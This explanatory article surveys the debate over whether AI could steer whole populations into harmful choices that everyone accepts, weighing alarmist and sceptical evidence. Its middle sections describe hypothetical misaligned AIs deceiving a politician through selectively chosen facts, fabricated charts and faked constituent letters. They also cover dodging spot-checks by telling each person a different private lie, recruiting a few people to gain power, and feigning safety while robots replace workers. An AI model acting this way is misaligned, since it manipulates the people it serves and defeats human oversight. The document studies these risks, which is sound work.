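# AI persuasion of whole populations and the hidden costs of choices that everyone accepts

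## What it means to steer a population through choices it accepts

AI persuasion occurs when artificial intelligence systems change people's beliefs or behaviour by communicating with them. Much of the research on it measures how far a conversation with a chatbot shifts someone's opinion on a policy question. A smaller body of writing, in AI safety and philosophy, considers the more extreme possibility that an advanced AI might lead most of a country, or most of humanity, to make a choice that each person sees as a gain but that does severe damage years later. People would vote for the change or sign up for it without being forced, and they would be glad they had.

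Persuasion was a large business long before AI. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) put the world's advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, about 0.75% of world output. Most of that money buys one message for many people, whereas an AI can hold separate conversations with millions of people at once. Burtell and Woodside warned that this could shift mass opinion quickly and contribute to a loss of human control over the future. The leading AI systems already have at least 700 million weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts.

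### The terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means. A woman who talks her neighbour into joining a choir has persuaded him. Coercion doesn't count as persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish the two in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* on the grounds that persuasion works through a person's own thinking and the person can in principle resist it. This definition is broader than that of some writers, who use "persuasion" only for honest argument. The broader definition suits AI better because a system instructed to change someone's mind is likely to mix good arguments with tricks.

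Rational persuasion uses honest reasons and evidence that the person can assess. For example, a mechanic shows a customer the worn brake pad, and the customer pays for a new one. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), this kind of persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny.

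Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement, usually without their noticing. For example, an estate agent might invent a rival bidder to hurry a buyer. But some manipulation is hard to miss. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) includes guilt trips and nagging in its list of everyday tactics. Philosophers still disagree about what all these cases have in common, and some doubt that they share anything.

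Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to someone's reasoning, and on their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is damage from what the person then believes or does, and manipulation may or may not cause it. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that rational persuasion can also lead to a harmful outcome, for instance when people lack access to an important piece of information. So honest arguments alone could harm a whole population if they left out something important.

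A win-win choice is one that everyone consulted expects, when making it, to leave them better off, as when two neighbours split the price of a lawnmower. Because the definition concerns expectations, a win-win choice can still turn out badly for everyone who made it. The definition also leaves out people who weren't consulted, such as the children who inherit the arrangement.

Persuasion happens at population scale when it influences a large share of a country or of humanity. A campaign that gets most of a nation's drivers to wear seat belts works at this scale, unlike a doctor who talks one patient out of smoking. Akbulut and colleagues note that harm too slight to worry about in one person may add up to a large harm across a society.

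Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form, check and revise beliefs by their own judgement, including their judgement of whom to trust. A patient exercises it when she accepts her doctor's diagnosis but asks for a second opinion if the treatment fails. This autonomy is compatible with relying on others. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that patients have good reason to trust clinicians, whose training and experience usually put them in a better position to recommend a treatment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should also, by default, defer strongly to an AI with a well-established advantage in some field, as long as they still consider their own reasons and stay ready to stop deferring. In practice, people range from treating AI as an instrument to deferring to it almost completely, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic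 Authority* (2026).

### An invented case: the household service

Suppose the government of a country with ten million households offers each of them an AI service that files their taxes, claims their benefits, finds the cheapest electricity tariff and books their hospital appointments. The average household saves five hours a month and $1,200 a year, complaints fall, and within four years nearly everyone has signed up. The offices that used to do this work stand empty, so the government closes them, and the clerks retire or find other jobs. By the twelfth year, no public employee can do the work by hand or judge whether the service was right to refuse a claim or move a patient down a waiting list. Then the service starts making bad decisions, and the government has no staff who can take over.

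The household service and its figures are fictional, but there is evidence of a modest form of one part of the story, the fading of human skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided, three months after AI support was introduced. They also cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A 6% drop leaves most of a skill in place, though. The story depends on something close to total loss, and closed offices contribute more to that than clerks' fading skills.

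Very little of the story depends on eloquence. The persuader has a good offer, so ordinary skill may be enough to get it accepted, and the advertisements for it could be accurate in every line. In the usual picture of dangerous persuasion, by contrast, a machine with uncanny rhetorical skill talks people into something they would otherwise reject.

### Five premises

For something like the household service to happen in earnest, five things have to be true. Each of them can be false.

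1. The AI can change most people's choices. Shifting the answers that people give in a survey falls short of this. Burtell and Woodside borrow an older distinction from psychology between an opinion, which is a person's usual reply to a question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something. They add that a person may seem persuaded and show no lasting change in behaviour. In the invented country people have to enrol and stay enrolled. Telling a pollster that they like the idea would change nothing.

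2. The AI can reach them. Seven hundred million weekly users are less than a tenth of humanity, and Bengio and colleagues report very uneven use: over half the population in some countries, probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Their figures describe 2025, and the user count for ChatGPT alone had more than tripled in about a year. An AI may not need a conversation with everybody, either. If a parliament makes the household service the standard way of paying tax, people who have never opened a chatbot come along too.

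3. The choice brings real gains now and a large cost later. This premise can fail in two ways. If the gains are fake, households notice within months and leave, as they would leave any bad product. If the later cost is small, the country has an ordinary improvement with ordinary drawbacks.

4. People and institutions miss the cost before they agree. Institutions here include auditors, courts, newspapers, universities and opposition parties, whose job is partly to see what a busy household will not. A parliament that foresees the loss of its clerks, debates it and decides that the savings are worth the risk may be making a mistake. It is still making it with open eyes, which is a different problem.

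5. People cannot undo the choice in time. The name for this is lock-in: a state that people can no longer leave at an acceptable cost, even if they come to regret it. The household service might never lock anyone in if the government kept a few hundred clerks in training and made them run one district by hand every year.

The claim requires all five premises, so its probability is that of the first premise multiplied by that of each later one, given that the ones before it hold. If every factor is 80%, the product is about 33%. If every factor is 50%, it is about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that modest disagreements about single premises can greatly change the probability of the whole claim.

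The phrase "given that the ones before it hold" also matters, because the premises are connected. An AI that most people consult every day has already reached them and is well placed to shape what they hear about the costs of a proposal. Someone who judged each premise in isolation and then multiplied the probabilities could put the risk too low. The figure also covers only a single choice, and a society that lives with AI for decades will face many.

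### Who does the steering

Jones and Bergen follow common practice in separating misuse, where people deliberately use an AI to do harm, from misalignment, where harm comes without the user intending it, for instance because training has taught the system to produce plausible statements instead of true ones. For a whole population, it helps to separate three cases: an AI with its own aims does the steering, the people who control an AI do it, or it happens without anyone directing it.

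The 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture an AI with its own aims as a salesman. If an AI has given excellent advice for years, people have good reason to trust it, and its rare false claims look just like its true ones. Often it would not even have to lie, because it could stress some evidence and leave out other evidence, though by its own account the post defends this point only loosely. If such a system ran the household service, it would report every saving accurately and never mention the training budget for clerks.

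The people who control an AI could get the same result on purpose. The post mentions foreign states that tamper with a model's training to plant a secret loyalty. But the controllers need not be foreign or hidden. Burtell and Woodside worry that human beliefs may come to depend on the very small group that administers the systems. In the invented country, this could be a contractor who wants to be impossible to replace, or a minister who benefits when nobody can check the waiting lists.

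Many systems that each offer people what they want can together change a society in ways nobody chose. This kind of steering is the hardest to picture and perhaps the easiest to bring about. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, illustrates how it could happen. Its developers optimised it for long conversations, and any effect on its users' social habits was a by-product. Burtell and Woodside report that it averaged 23 exchanges per session, compared with nine between humans texting each other, and had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Because AI can influence people in ways nobody intended, they leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. They cite the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who in 2022 came to believe that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of it.

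Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes the large-scale version of this worry, in which humans lose influence through incremental AI development, without any coordinated grab for power. The worry also covers an honest but mistaken AI that everyone follows. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger danger may come after engineers have solved alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers intend) in some narrow sense, while people still lack the philosophical competence to handle powerful persuasion well.

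A household in the invented country could not tell these histories apart, because it gets the same letter about the same savings in each. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the outcome, because it changes why people miss the cost. A scheming AI or contractor conceals the cost, and an investigator who discovers the concealment can act on it. If no one is steering, there may be no lie to discover. Each office closed because its waiting room was empty, and every official who signed a closure order had a sensible reason.

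### Three positions

Nobody in this debate has to reject all five premises, and the main positions differ in which ones they doubt.

The first position is that AI could lead most people into a harmful choice. Its defenders think all five premises could be true together, mainly because people come to trust a useful AI, and the AI or its owners can later exploit that trust.

Others argue that people are too hard to influence in large numbers. They dispute the premises about changing choices and about reach, for reasons like those Bengio and colleagues list: getting a message to people often costs more than producing it, rival messages compete with it, and being wrong has more serious consequences for people in real life than in a laboratory.

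The remaining view is that accepting AI's advice and offers is mostly reasonable. Its defenders can grant that AI reaches and influences nearly everyone, but they dispute that a large cost usually follows, that people would fail to foresee it, and that they could not turn back. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit in January 2025, questioned the cost by pointing to the industrial revolution. He wrote that the aristocracy lost relative power then, but that individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse as a result.

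The two sceptical views give conflicting reasons not to worry. One is that people will mostly not listen to AI, and the other is that they will listen and will usually be right to.

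## The case that AI could lead most people into a harmful choice

Some defenders of this case have deliberate steering in mind, while others describe a result that nobody intends. The deliberate versions are easier to picture but also easier to argue against.

### Persuading everybody

In the most extreme version, humanity goes extinct without violence or a visible takeover. Over years or decades, people come to feel that having children isn't worth it. They reach this conclusion through conversations, books and films, as they do most of their convictions, and they would say they had thought it through for themselves. An AI may have planned the change, or it may have happened by accident because language models spread so many new ideas that a few of them drained people's wish to carry on.

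The psychology in this story is believable. People changed by a sermon or a novel usually feel that they see more clearly than before, and they defend their new view with reasons. But people who have changed their minds for good reasons feel the same way, so no one can use the feeling to tell the two cases apart. This makes the story hard to support or refute.

The case is weakest in its claim that AI could lead everybody to give up having children. An argument that persuades a student in Seoul may not persuade a farmer in Niger. Defenders reply that an AI could write a separate message for each person and work on it for years. Or many partial causes could add up, they say, with some people giving up on families because of an argument and others because they prefer an artificial companion. Selection is another problem, because people who resist such arguments would go on having children,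 and the next generation would descend from them. Defenders answer that selection takes many generations, while the decline could take only one.

Suppose that 98% of the world's eight billion people have no children, while the other 2% have three per couple. That second group would start at 160 million, grow by half each generation, and reach eight billion in about ten generations. Humanity would suffer an enormous loss but survive. To cause extinction, the AI would have to persuade practically everyone, including religious communities that treat having children as a duty, while governments publish the number of births every year. The scenario is more useful as an illustration of harm that people choose willingly than as a forecast.

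### Trusting a good adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the forum post that replaces the salesman with a trusted adviser, assumes much less persuasive power. Its AI can get most people to do something slightly crazy, meaning a little beyond what their society considers reasonable. It cannot convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, and it probably wouldn't need to. In the post's scenario, which resembles tabletop exercises by the team behind the well-known forecast *AI 2027*, AIs beat humans at every remote job and have made AI research a hundred times faster. The post also makes some openly pessimistic assumptions. The AI tries hard to spread particular falsehoods, different AIs cooperate, and nobody has taken precautions.

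In the example, an AI tells a busy politician that a long-serving adviser is secretly working against her. Over the next month, her chief of staff remarks that the adviser is hardly ever at his desk. A think tank publishes charts, fabricated by the AI, which show that his foreign-policy advice was poor. Constituents write in to demand action on the issue he told her to ignore, and the AI wrote or amplified many of their letters. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest it can find. She also remembers that after she dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

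The argument built on this example has several steps, and they aren't equally strong. The first is that AI can reach people in government. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and legislative staff already use AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates. An official who avoids chatbots will still read memos and web pages that an AI helped to write. This step seems right, but officials don't have to believe what they read from an AI.

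The post argues that officials will have every incentive to believe their AI. It lists eight things that shape what people believe, among them a source's past usefulness, the opinions of colleagues, repetition, self-interest and fit with existing beliefs. A capable AI could exploit nearly all of them. The hardest to exploit is the habit of checking claims, which the post expects most officials to lack. The incentive to believe the AI has little to do with what it is claiming. If the politician gets a hundred useful answers from her AI for every false one, she gains by believing it in general, and so she also believes what it says about her adviser.

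The post doesn't include an estimate of how far selective evidence could replace lying, but a small calculation gives an idea. Suppose twenty true, independent facts bear on whether the adviser is disloyal. Ten of them each double the odds that he is, and ten halve them. Someone who sees all twenty ends up where she began. Someone who sees only the ten incriminating facts, and takes them for a fair sample, should multiply her odds by 2^10, or about a thousand. Even six facts against him and three in his favour would raise an even chance of disloyalty to 89%. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because the listener's only mistake is about how the AI chose the facts. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

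Someone might still tell the politician the truth, but the post is pessimistic about this and points to tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The AI also filters what reaches her. If a man who lost his job because of the lie gets into her office and pleads his case, she will weigh his one argument against the dozens she has already heard. A rival AI could expose the deception if it had a reason to and was in a position to, but a politician who sees two AIs contradict each other might trust both of them less, pick a favourite, or blame a glitch. Smokers did eventually learn the truth, though only after decades and a great many deaths, so the tobacco example seems to support the claim that correction can come too late and to count against the claim that it never comes.

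The last step in the post's argument is that people who stay suspicious of their AI will be slower than people who trust theirs and will lose out to them, much as a firm that ties its employees up in rules loses out to one that doesn't. This is true of people who check everything, but much less true of people who check a little. Banks, for example, count the money in their tellers' tills every day and stay in business.

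Light checking also becomes more effective as the audience grows, which complicates the argument that AI could mislead a whole population. If one politician checks a random 1% of what her AI tells her, she has a 1% chance of catching any particular lie. If the AI tells the same lie to ten thousand officials who each check 1%, about a hundred of them will catch it. The post's AI is therefore most dangerous when it tells each person a different lie about something private, such as an adviser's loyalty. A nationwide choice is public and many people examine it at once, so the AI would do better to rely on true but selected facts, which survive checking, and on its control over whether the people who notice something hear of one another.

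### Persuading a few people in the right places

An AI might get a population to follow it without persuading most of the population. If it were only slightly better at persuasion than the most charismatic humans, it could win over a few dozen capable, discontented people who would never otherwise have found or trusted each other, and coordinate their work. One might introduce it to a minister, another might improve its software, and a third might discredit its critics. Or it could concentrate on persuading the head of an AI company whose products already reach hundreds of millions of people. Human political leaders have started with small movements and ended up in charge of states, so gaining power this way can't require superhuman ability.

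The obvious reply is that we remember the few who succeeded. Most people who try to take over a country fail, and those who succeed usually need a war or an economic collapse to help them. Societies also react, unlike software, where a flaw stays open until somebody fixes it. Rivals, journalists and police notice a person who is gathering power and start to get in the way.

Defenders answer that an AI could wait for a crisis and could back many people at once. If each of thirty ambitious people had a 5% chance of reaching high office with its help, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 79%. The true figure would be lower by an unknown amount, because the first exposed conspiracy would put everyone on guard against the others.

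Suppose the AI does win over a government or a company. If it still needs humans to run power stations and factories, it can't do much harm without their help. Its best move would be to convince people that it is safe, then help them build robots that make human workers unnecessary. Most people would welcome both the reassurance and the robots whether or not the AI was safe, so a country being deceived would look much like a country whose AI really was safe, at least from outside.

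This version fits the invented household service better than the other two do, because only a minister and a few senior officials have to believe that closing the old offices is wise.

### The objection that an AI would have faster means

An AI that could talk billions of people out of having children could presumably also design a virus that sterilises them, or find a few followers willing to release one. It's hard to see why it would spend decades persuading people instead. This objection seriously weakens the extinction story, and it applies to any plan in which a very capable AI needs nearly everyone's consent. But it assumes that the AI is good at everything at once, and that whoever is directing the persuasion wants people gone.

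*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 report by Barnes based heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, supports the assumption about ability. It suggests that AI might become good at persuasion before it becomes good at long-range planning. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, skilled humans provide examples to imitate, and developers can quickly find out whether it worked by asking the listener. Barnes estimates that with $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI and report their opinions afterwards. Developers have no comparable way to train an AI to carry out plans over months or years in the real world.

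Barnes defined three levels of persuasive AI and estimated the chance that each would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

| System | What would count as success, in about half of cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | A person who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like, and for the next few days trusts it above other sources | 15% |
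| Companion | After some months the person has an emotional bond with the AI, which affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | The person relies on the AI for questions they can't check themselves, and lets it filter most of their information | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", and they date from before chatbots had a mass audience. AI may instead overtake people in mathematics and programming well before it does in persuasion, because humans have always persuaded each other and resisted persuasion, while hardly anyone's survival has ever depended on advanced mathematics. The report also acknowledges that even if persuasion came first, its lead might be short. Once an AI can plan better than people, manipulation is only one of its tools, and the wider concern about power-seeking AI matters more.

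Caution could also make an AI prefer persuasion. If a plan to release a virus fails, people will try to shut down whatever was behind it, but a failed attempt at persuasion looks like an ineffective advertisement. So an AI that isn't sure of winning a fight has some reason to choose a method that nobody resists. It would also have to be willing to wait, even though a slow plan gives investigators more time to discover it and competitors more time to build something stronger.

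The assumption about motive is even weaker. A government that wants obedient citizens has no reason to start a plague, and neither does a company that wants subscribers. The people who control an AI want a living and contented population, and persuasion may well be the fastest means they have. The objection also doesn't apply to cases in which nobody chose a means.

### Ideologies that stop losing followers

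Political campaigns already use software to test slogans and to decide which voter sees which message. AI could improve each of these tools a little and add others, such as a coach that listens to a conversation and suggests what to say next. Any group with something to promote would want them, partly because its opponents had them. The largest groups would have the most money and data, so their tools would improve fastest. In this account, each group only wants to stop losing arguments, and none plans to damage a society's ability to reason.

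A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* gives a rough estimate that doesn't involve charismatic chatbots. The commenter supposes that in 2020 each weekly hour of slanted media moved a person 2 percentile points along the political spectrum, and that AI tools double this effect and make censorship a hundred times cheaper. Someone who spends five hours a week on such material would then move 20 points instead of 10. These figures are guesses, and the first seems to overstate the media's influence, but they show that the worry doesn't depend on a spectacular advance in rhetoric.

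In Barnes's own mechanism, AI helps ideologies keep followers more than it helps them win new ones. Many people want their ideology to last and spread, and ideologies that encourage this desire tend to grow. But children drift away, converts lose interest, and ideas change as people pass them on, which has always limited that growth. Highly persuasive AI could prevent much of this. Parents who feared that another group's AI would persuade their children would then have a reason to let them hear only approved material, which would strengthen the effect.

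A hypothetical faith shows how much retention matters. Its members have three children per couple, and 60% of the children keep the faith. Each generation of believers is then 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as large as the last, so the faith slowly dies out. If AI tutors and companions raise retention to 90%, the multiplier becomes 1.35, and the group more than quadruples in five generations without converting any outsiders. With many groups doing this, Barnes expects at worst a society of isolated groups that can't cooperate, or a stable authoritarian state if one group controls the technology. In both cases, people lose the ability to discover together that they were wrong.

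One of the report's pessimistic scenarios shows how people might agree to a harmful choice. Schools try AI tutors as a supplement, and pupils do better in tests because each gets individual attention. Within ten years the tutors are the main way of teaching. They handle unusual questions badly, and some governments train them to instil an ideology, but no parent wants their child to fall behind in exams. The report also describes a point of no return, when persuasive systems are so widespread that whoever controls them can redirect any effort to make AI truthful towards their own ends.

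Barnes nonetheless judged the whole problem to be perhaps a tenth the size of the standard failures of alignment. Barnes adds in a note that the two overlap, and that about a quarter of the existential catastrophes resembling alignment failures might involve society-wide persuasion. That estimate of a tenth is therefore a better guide to the danger of persuasion on its own than to how often it would contribute to other dangers. Barnes also cautions that people have often announced a decline in public reasoning and have usually been wrong.

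The lock-in argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but weak on its size. Nobody has shown that an AI tutor can raise retention from 60% to 90%, and teenagers are good at rejecting what their parents and schools agree on. The argument also describes many groups becoming more fixed in their different beliefs, which differs from most of humanity making a single choice. The two are linked because a divided society would be worse at examining any large offer made later.

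### Convincing arguments without a test of truth

Barnes noted that training an AI to persuade is easier than training it to explain correctly. A developer can measure persuasion by asking people whether an argument convinced them, but needs an expert to judge whether it was correct. Another comment under *Risks from AI persuasion* says that this difference in difficulty is greatest in philosophy, where people have little idea what would make an explanation correct.

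Developers can tell that a programming answer is wrong when the program fails, but they have no such test for moral arguments. Suppose they train a system on moral arguments, and the people who rate them accept a sound argument half the time and a slick but unsound one 70% of the time. Training that rewards acceptance will push the system towards the slick arguments, even though nobody has told it to deceive.

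Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety, expects that unless AI development pauses soon, AI will speed up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people far more than philosophy and long-range strategy. The last two lack good data and feedback that is quick and easy to get. He thinks progress in them might even slow down, because AIs would produce plausible ideas and convince people that those ideas were true, or convince people that their own bad ideas were good. Dai sees early signs in reports of sycophancy, where chatbots flatter their users, and of "AI psychosis", where users develop delusions in long conversations with them.

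Some future choices facing whole populations could depend on a philosophical question, even though few people read philosophy. For example, an AI might offer to copy people's minds into a simulated world without illness or old age, in a process that kills the original bodies. The copies might report that they are delighted, but whether the people who accepted have survived, or have died and left behind convincing replicas, is a question about personal identity that no experiment settles. If the AI's arguments were persuasive but wrong, billions of people might accept the offer and die, and none of them could report the mistake.

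Dai is more pessimistic about philosophy than most. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* he recalls repeatedly accusing the whole of academic philosophy of being overconfident in its reasoning and of not appreciating how hard the subject is. His interview in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* discusses whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, a question on which much of this argument depends. Humans have abandoned some terrible moral ideas without ever having a test for correct philosophy, which gives some reason for optimism, but they did so slowly, through arguments that other humans had written and had time to answer. The early signs that Dai mentions concern individual users, so they don't show that an entire field of thought is getting worse.

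### Human influence fading by degrees

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and five co-authors give the most developed account of harm that no one plots. They begin with why economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but the larger reason, they argue, is that the systems can't run without people. Hardly anyone notices this dependence because everyone has always been able to count on it.

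The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. People can buy coffee because somebody pays them for their work, and firms produce coffee because people can buy it. If AI does the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses to one that replaces them. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which speeds up the change even before the machines are ready. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything. While wages were rising, anyone who judged automation by them would vote for more of it.

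States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks losing all of this. Kulveit and co-authors compare a state that lives on the profits of AI to one that lives on oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. The comparison is a good one, but oil wealth doesn't always have the same outcome. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so already strong institutions may survive a government's new source of income.

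The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with their community. This has limited how harmful an ideology could be. If AIs also create, repeat and consume ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading after the human communities that adopted it collapsed. Meanwhile, people would have good reasons to let AI into their lives, since it can offer patience and affection that many can't easily get from others.

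The paper argues that using one system to restrain another can make things worse. Suppose wages fall and the state gives everyone an income from the profits of AI. People can pay their rent again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. A country could also refuse to hand over so much work to AI, but its neighbours would then grow richer and better armed.

The early steps of this argument are stronger than the later ones. The paper cites labour's share of income, which stayed near 60% through electrification, the tractor and the computer. Its prediction that AI will be different depends on AI being able to replace human thought in nearly every job, including the new jobs that automation creates. That could well happen, but people could lose relative influence and still be able to afford food, so the paper needs a further mechanism to explain why they couldn't. It suggests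 that AI systems might outbid humans for land and energy, or that markets might stop supplying things that only humans need. People who still owned shares in the machines, or who could still enforce their property rights, would have some protection.

The amount of protection is disputed, and both sides cite the same history. Barnett used the British aristocracy to argue that a group can lose relative power and still live well. Kulveit and co-authors cite a 2025 essay by Millidge that draws a more pessimistic lesson from the English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the capital and still lost their power to entrepreneurs. The two readings are compatible, because most of the landowners lived comfortably after losing power, though in a country that other humans ran.

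## The case that people are too hard to move in large numbers

If AI made human labour unnecessary, people could lose influence without anyone persuading them of anything. Most of the other dangers depend on people going along with what an AI tells them, and psychologists and political scientists have a good deal of evidence that people seldom do. In studies of advertising, election campaigns and propaganda, they usually find that heavy spending on persuasion changes very few minds.

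### Why listeners evolved to be careful

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the most general argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and in a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He starts from a point Richard Dawkins and a colleague made decades ago about animal signals, that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening did more harm than good, listeners would evolve to stop, much as cave animals lose their sight.

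Even enemies can communicate on these terms. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs benefit from paying attention, because only a fit gazelle can jump like that and a fit gazelle would probably outrun them. A human foetus has no such honest way to show how much nourishment it needs. Mother and foetus both produce large amounts of hormones to counteract each other, and no useful information passes between them.

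Mercier thinks our ancestors began closed to most communication and became more open, whereas people often imagine that they believed everything and slowly learned suspicion. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to where something is, since they have little reason to trust each other. Humans rely on communication for almost everything, and they could become so open only because they also became good at checking what they were told. He calls this combination open vigilance, a new name for an idea from the 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and ask whether the source is competent and means well. When they can't check, they mostly keep the opinion they had. A flood of slick AI content would therefore make people more stubborn.

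*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) supports this view by citing a meta-analysis of news experiments that had more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling false news from true, and when they erred, they more often rejected a true story than believed a false one. Sacha Altay, a frequent critic of alarm about misinformation, also worked on the meta-analysis.

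The obvious reply is that this vigilance works best on strangers, while an AI could have given its users good advice for years. A sick gazelle can't fake the jump that shows it is healthy, but an AI that intends to mislead its users later can give excellent advice until then, just as an honest one can. Its record is therefore good evidence that it is competent, but poor evidence of its aims. Mercier seems to accept that the danger comes from trusted sources. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that a Harvard academic who gets something wrong on television misleads far more people than Russian bots do, Mercier agreed at once.

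There is also some doubt about how well people weigh arguments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbot GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as lower it. Participants were uncertain about the theory at the start, when checking an argument should help most.

Sceptics have a good answer to the point about trusted advisers: people resist persuasion even from those they trust most. Simon and Altay reviewed research on long-term romantic partners and found little evidence that people change their politics to match a partner's. Couples agree mainly because people choose partners who already share their views. This is a problem for Barnes, who compared a companion AI's influence to that of a charismatic partner. If partners have so little influence on politics, an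 AI could match one and still win very few votes.

Political views may be unusually hard to change, though. Many people who would never let a spouse choose their party let the spouse choose the bank, the insurance and the family doctor. The hypothetical household service depends on the kind of trust people give in these practical choices.

### Forty experiments and an average of zero

The sceptics' best evidence comes from field experiments on election campaigns. Researchers take a list of voters, choose some at random for a campaign to contact, and later compare their choices with those of everyone else on the list. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments and estimated an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold,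 and the average effect was again zero.

Online advertising has done little better. *Don't Panic (Yet)* describes an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters each received an average of 754 political ads over eight months. The ads had small effects on who turned out to vote, detectable only because the experiment was so large. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. Campaigns still keep spending, and the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion.

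Firms that sell shampoo or cars are freer to say what people like to hear, but their advertising is weak too. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 751 estimates of advertising's short-term effect on sales. The average elasticity was 0.12, so 1% more spending raised sales by 0.12%, and the median was 0.05. A firm that doubled its advertising would sell about 9% more at the average elasticity and 3.5% more at the median. The data end in 2004, so they mostly describe television and print, but the effect was already shrinking.

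People who worry about AI reply that these contacts were brief and one-way, since an ad can't answer an objection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI changed opinions significantly more than a fixed message written by an AI. This is a fair reply to the advertising studies, though 754 ads is a lot of contact even if each ad is brief. It's a weaker reply to Kalla and Broockman, because personal contact by a campaign usually involves a canvasser who can answer objections, and the average effect was still zero.

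Mercier mentions one experiment in which canvassers did have a small but detectable influence on attitudes, after spending 20 minutes on people's doorsteps talking about transgender rights. He thinks that many such conversations with friends, relatives and colleagues may help to explain large changes in opinion, such as the growth of support for gay marriage over 40 years. But he found it hard to imagine how anyone could do this at scale. An AI that can hold millions of conversations at once is one way, provided that people want to have them.

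The estimate of zero effect also comes from general elections, where both sides campaign and most voters have known for years which party they prefer. People have less to guide them when no party has yet opposed a proposal. They are probably easier to persuade in that case, though experiments on candidate elections can't show how much easier.

The sceptics' own summary of the evidence shows a more serious limit. Simon and Altay write that mass persuasion mostly fails when it doesn't fit people's incentives, preferences or values. Campaigns that urge people to stop smoking, for example, achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. This counts heavily against the story in which an AI talks humanity out of having children, since most people want them. It hardly counts against the household service, which saves people time and money. Win-win choices change people's incentives,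 as a higher cigarette price does.

### People differ too much for one message

How voters judge a message depends on their experience, income and friends, and on loyalties that often go back to childhood, so no single message suits them all. The usual reply is that AI can write a different message for each voter.

Sceptics doubt that tailoring messages to each reader helps much. Hackenburg and Margetts, whose work Simon and Altay cite, found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive but that tailoring them made no statistically detectable difference. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that highly customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. In the *Levers* study, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51%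 more convincing and certain instructions added 27%, while personal information about the user made much less difference.

Good tailoring also needs detailed, recent data, which campaigns often lack, and people dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information. Mercier adds that an argument made for one person is hard to pass on. Much persuasion happens when people repeat what they hear to friends, who may not care for an argument built around someone else.

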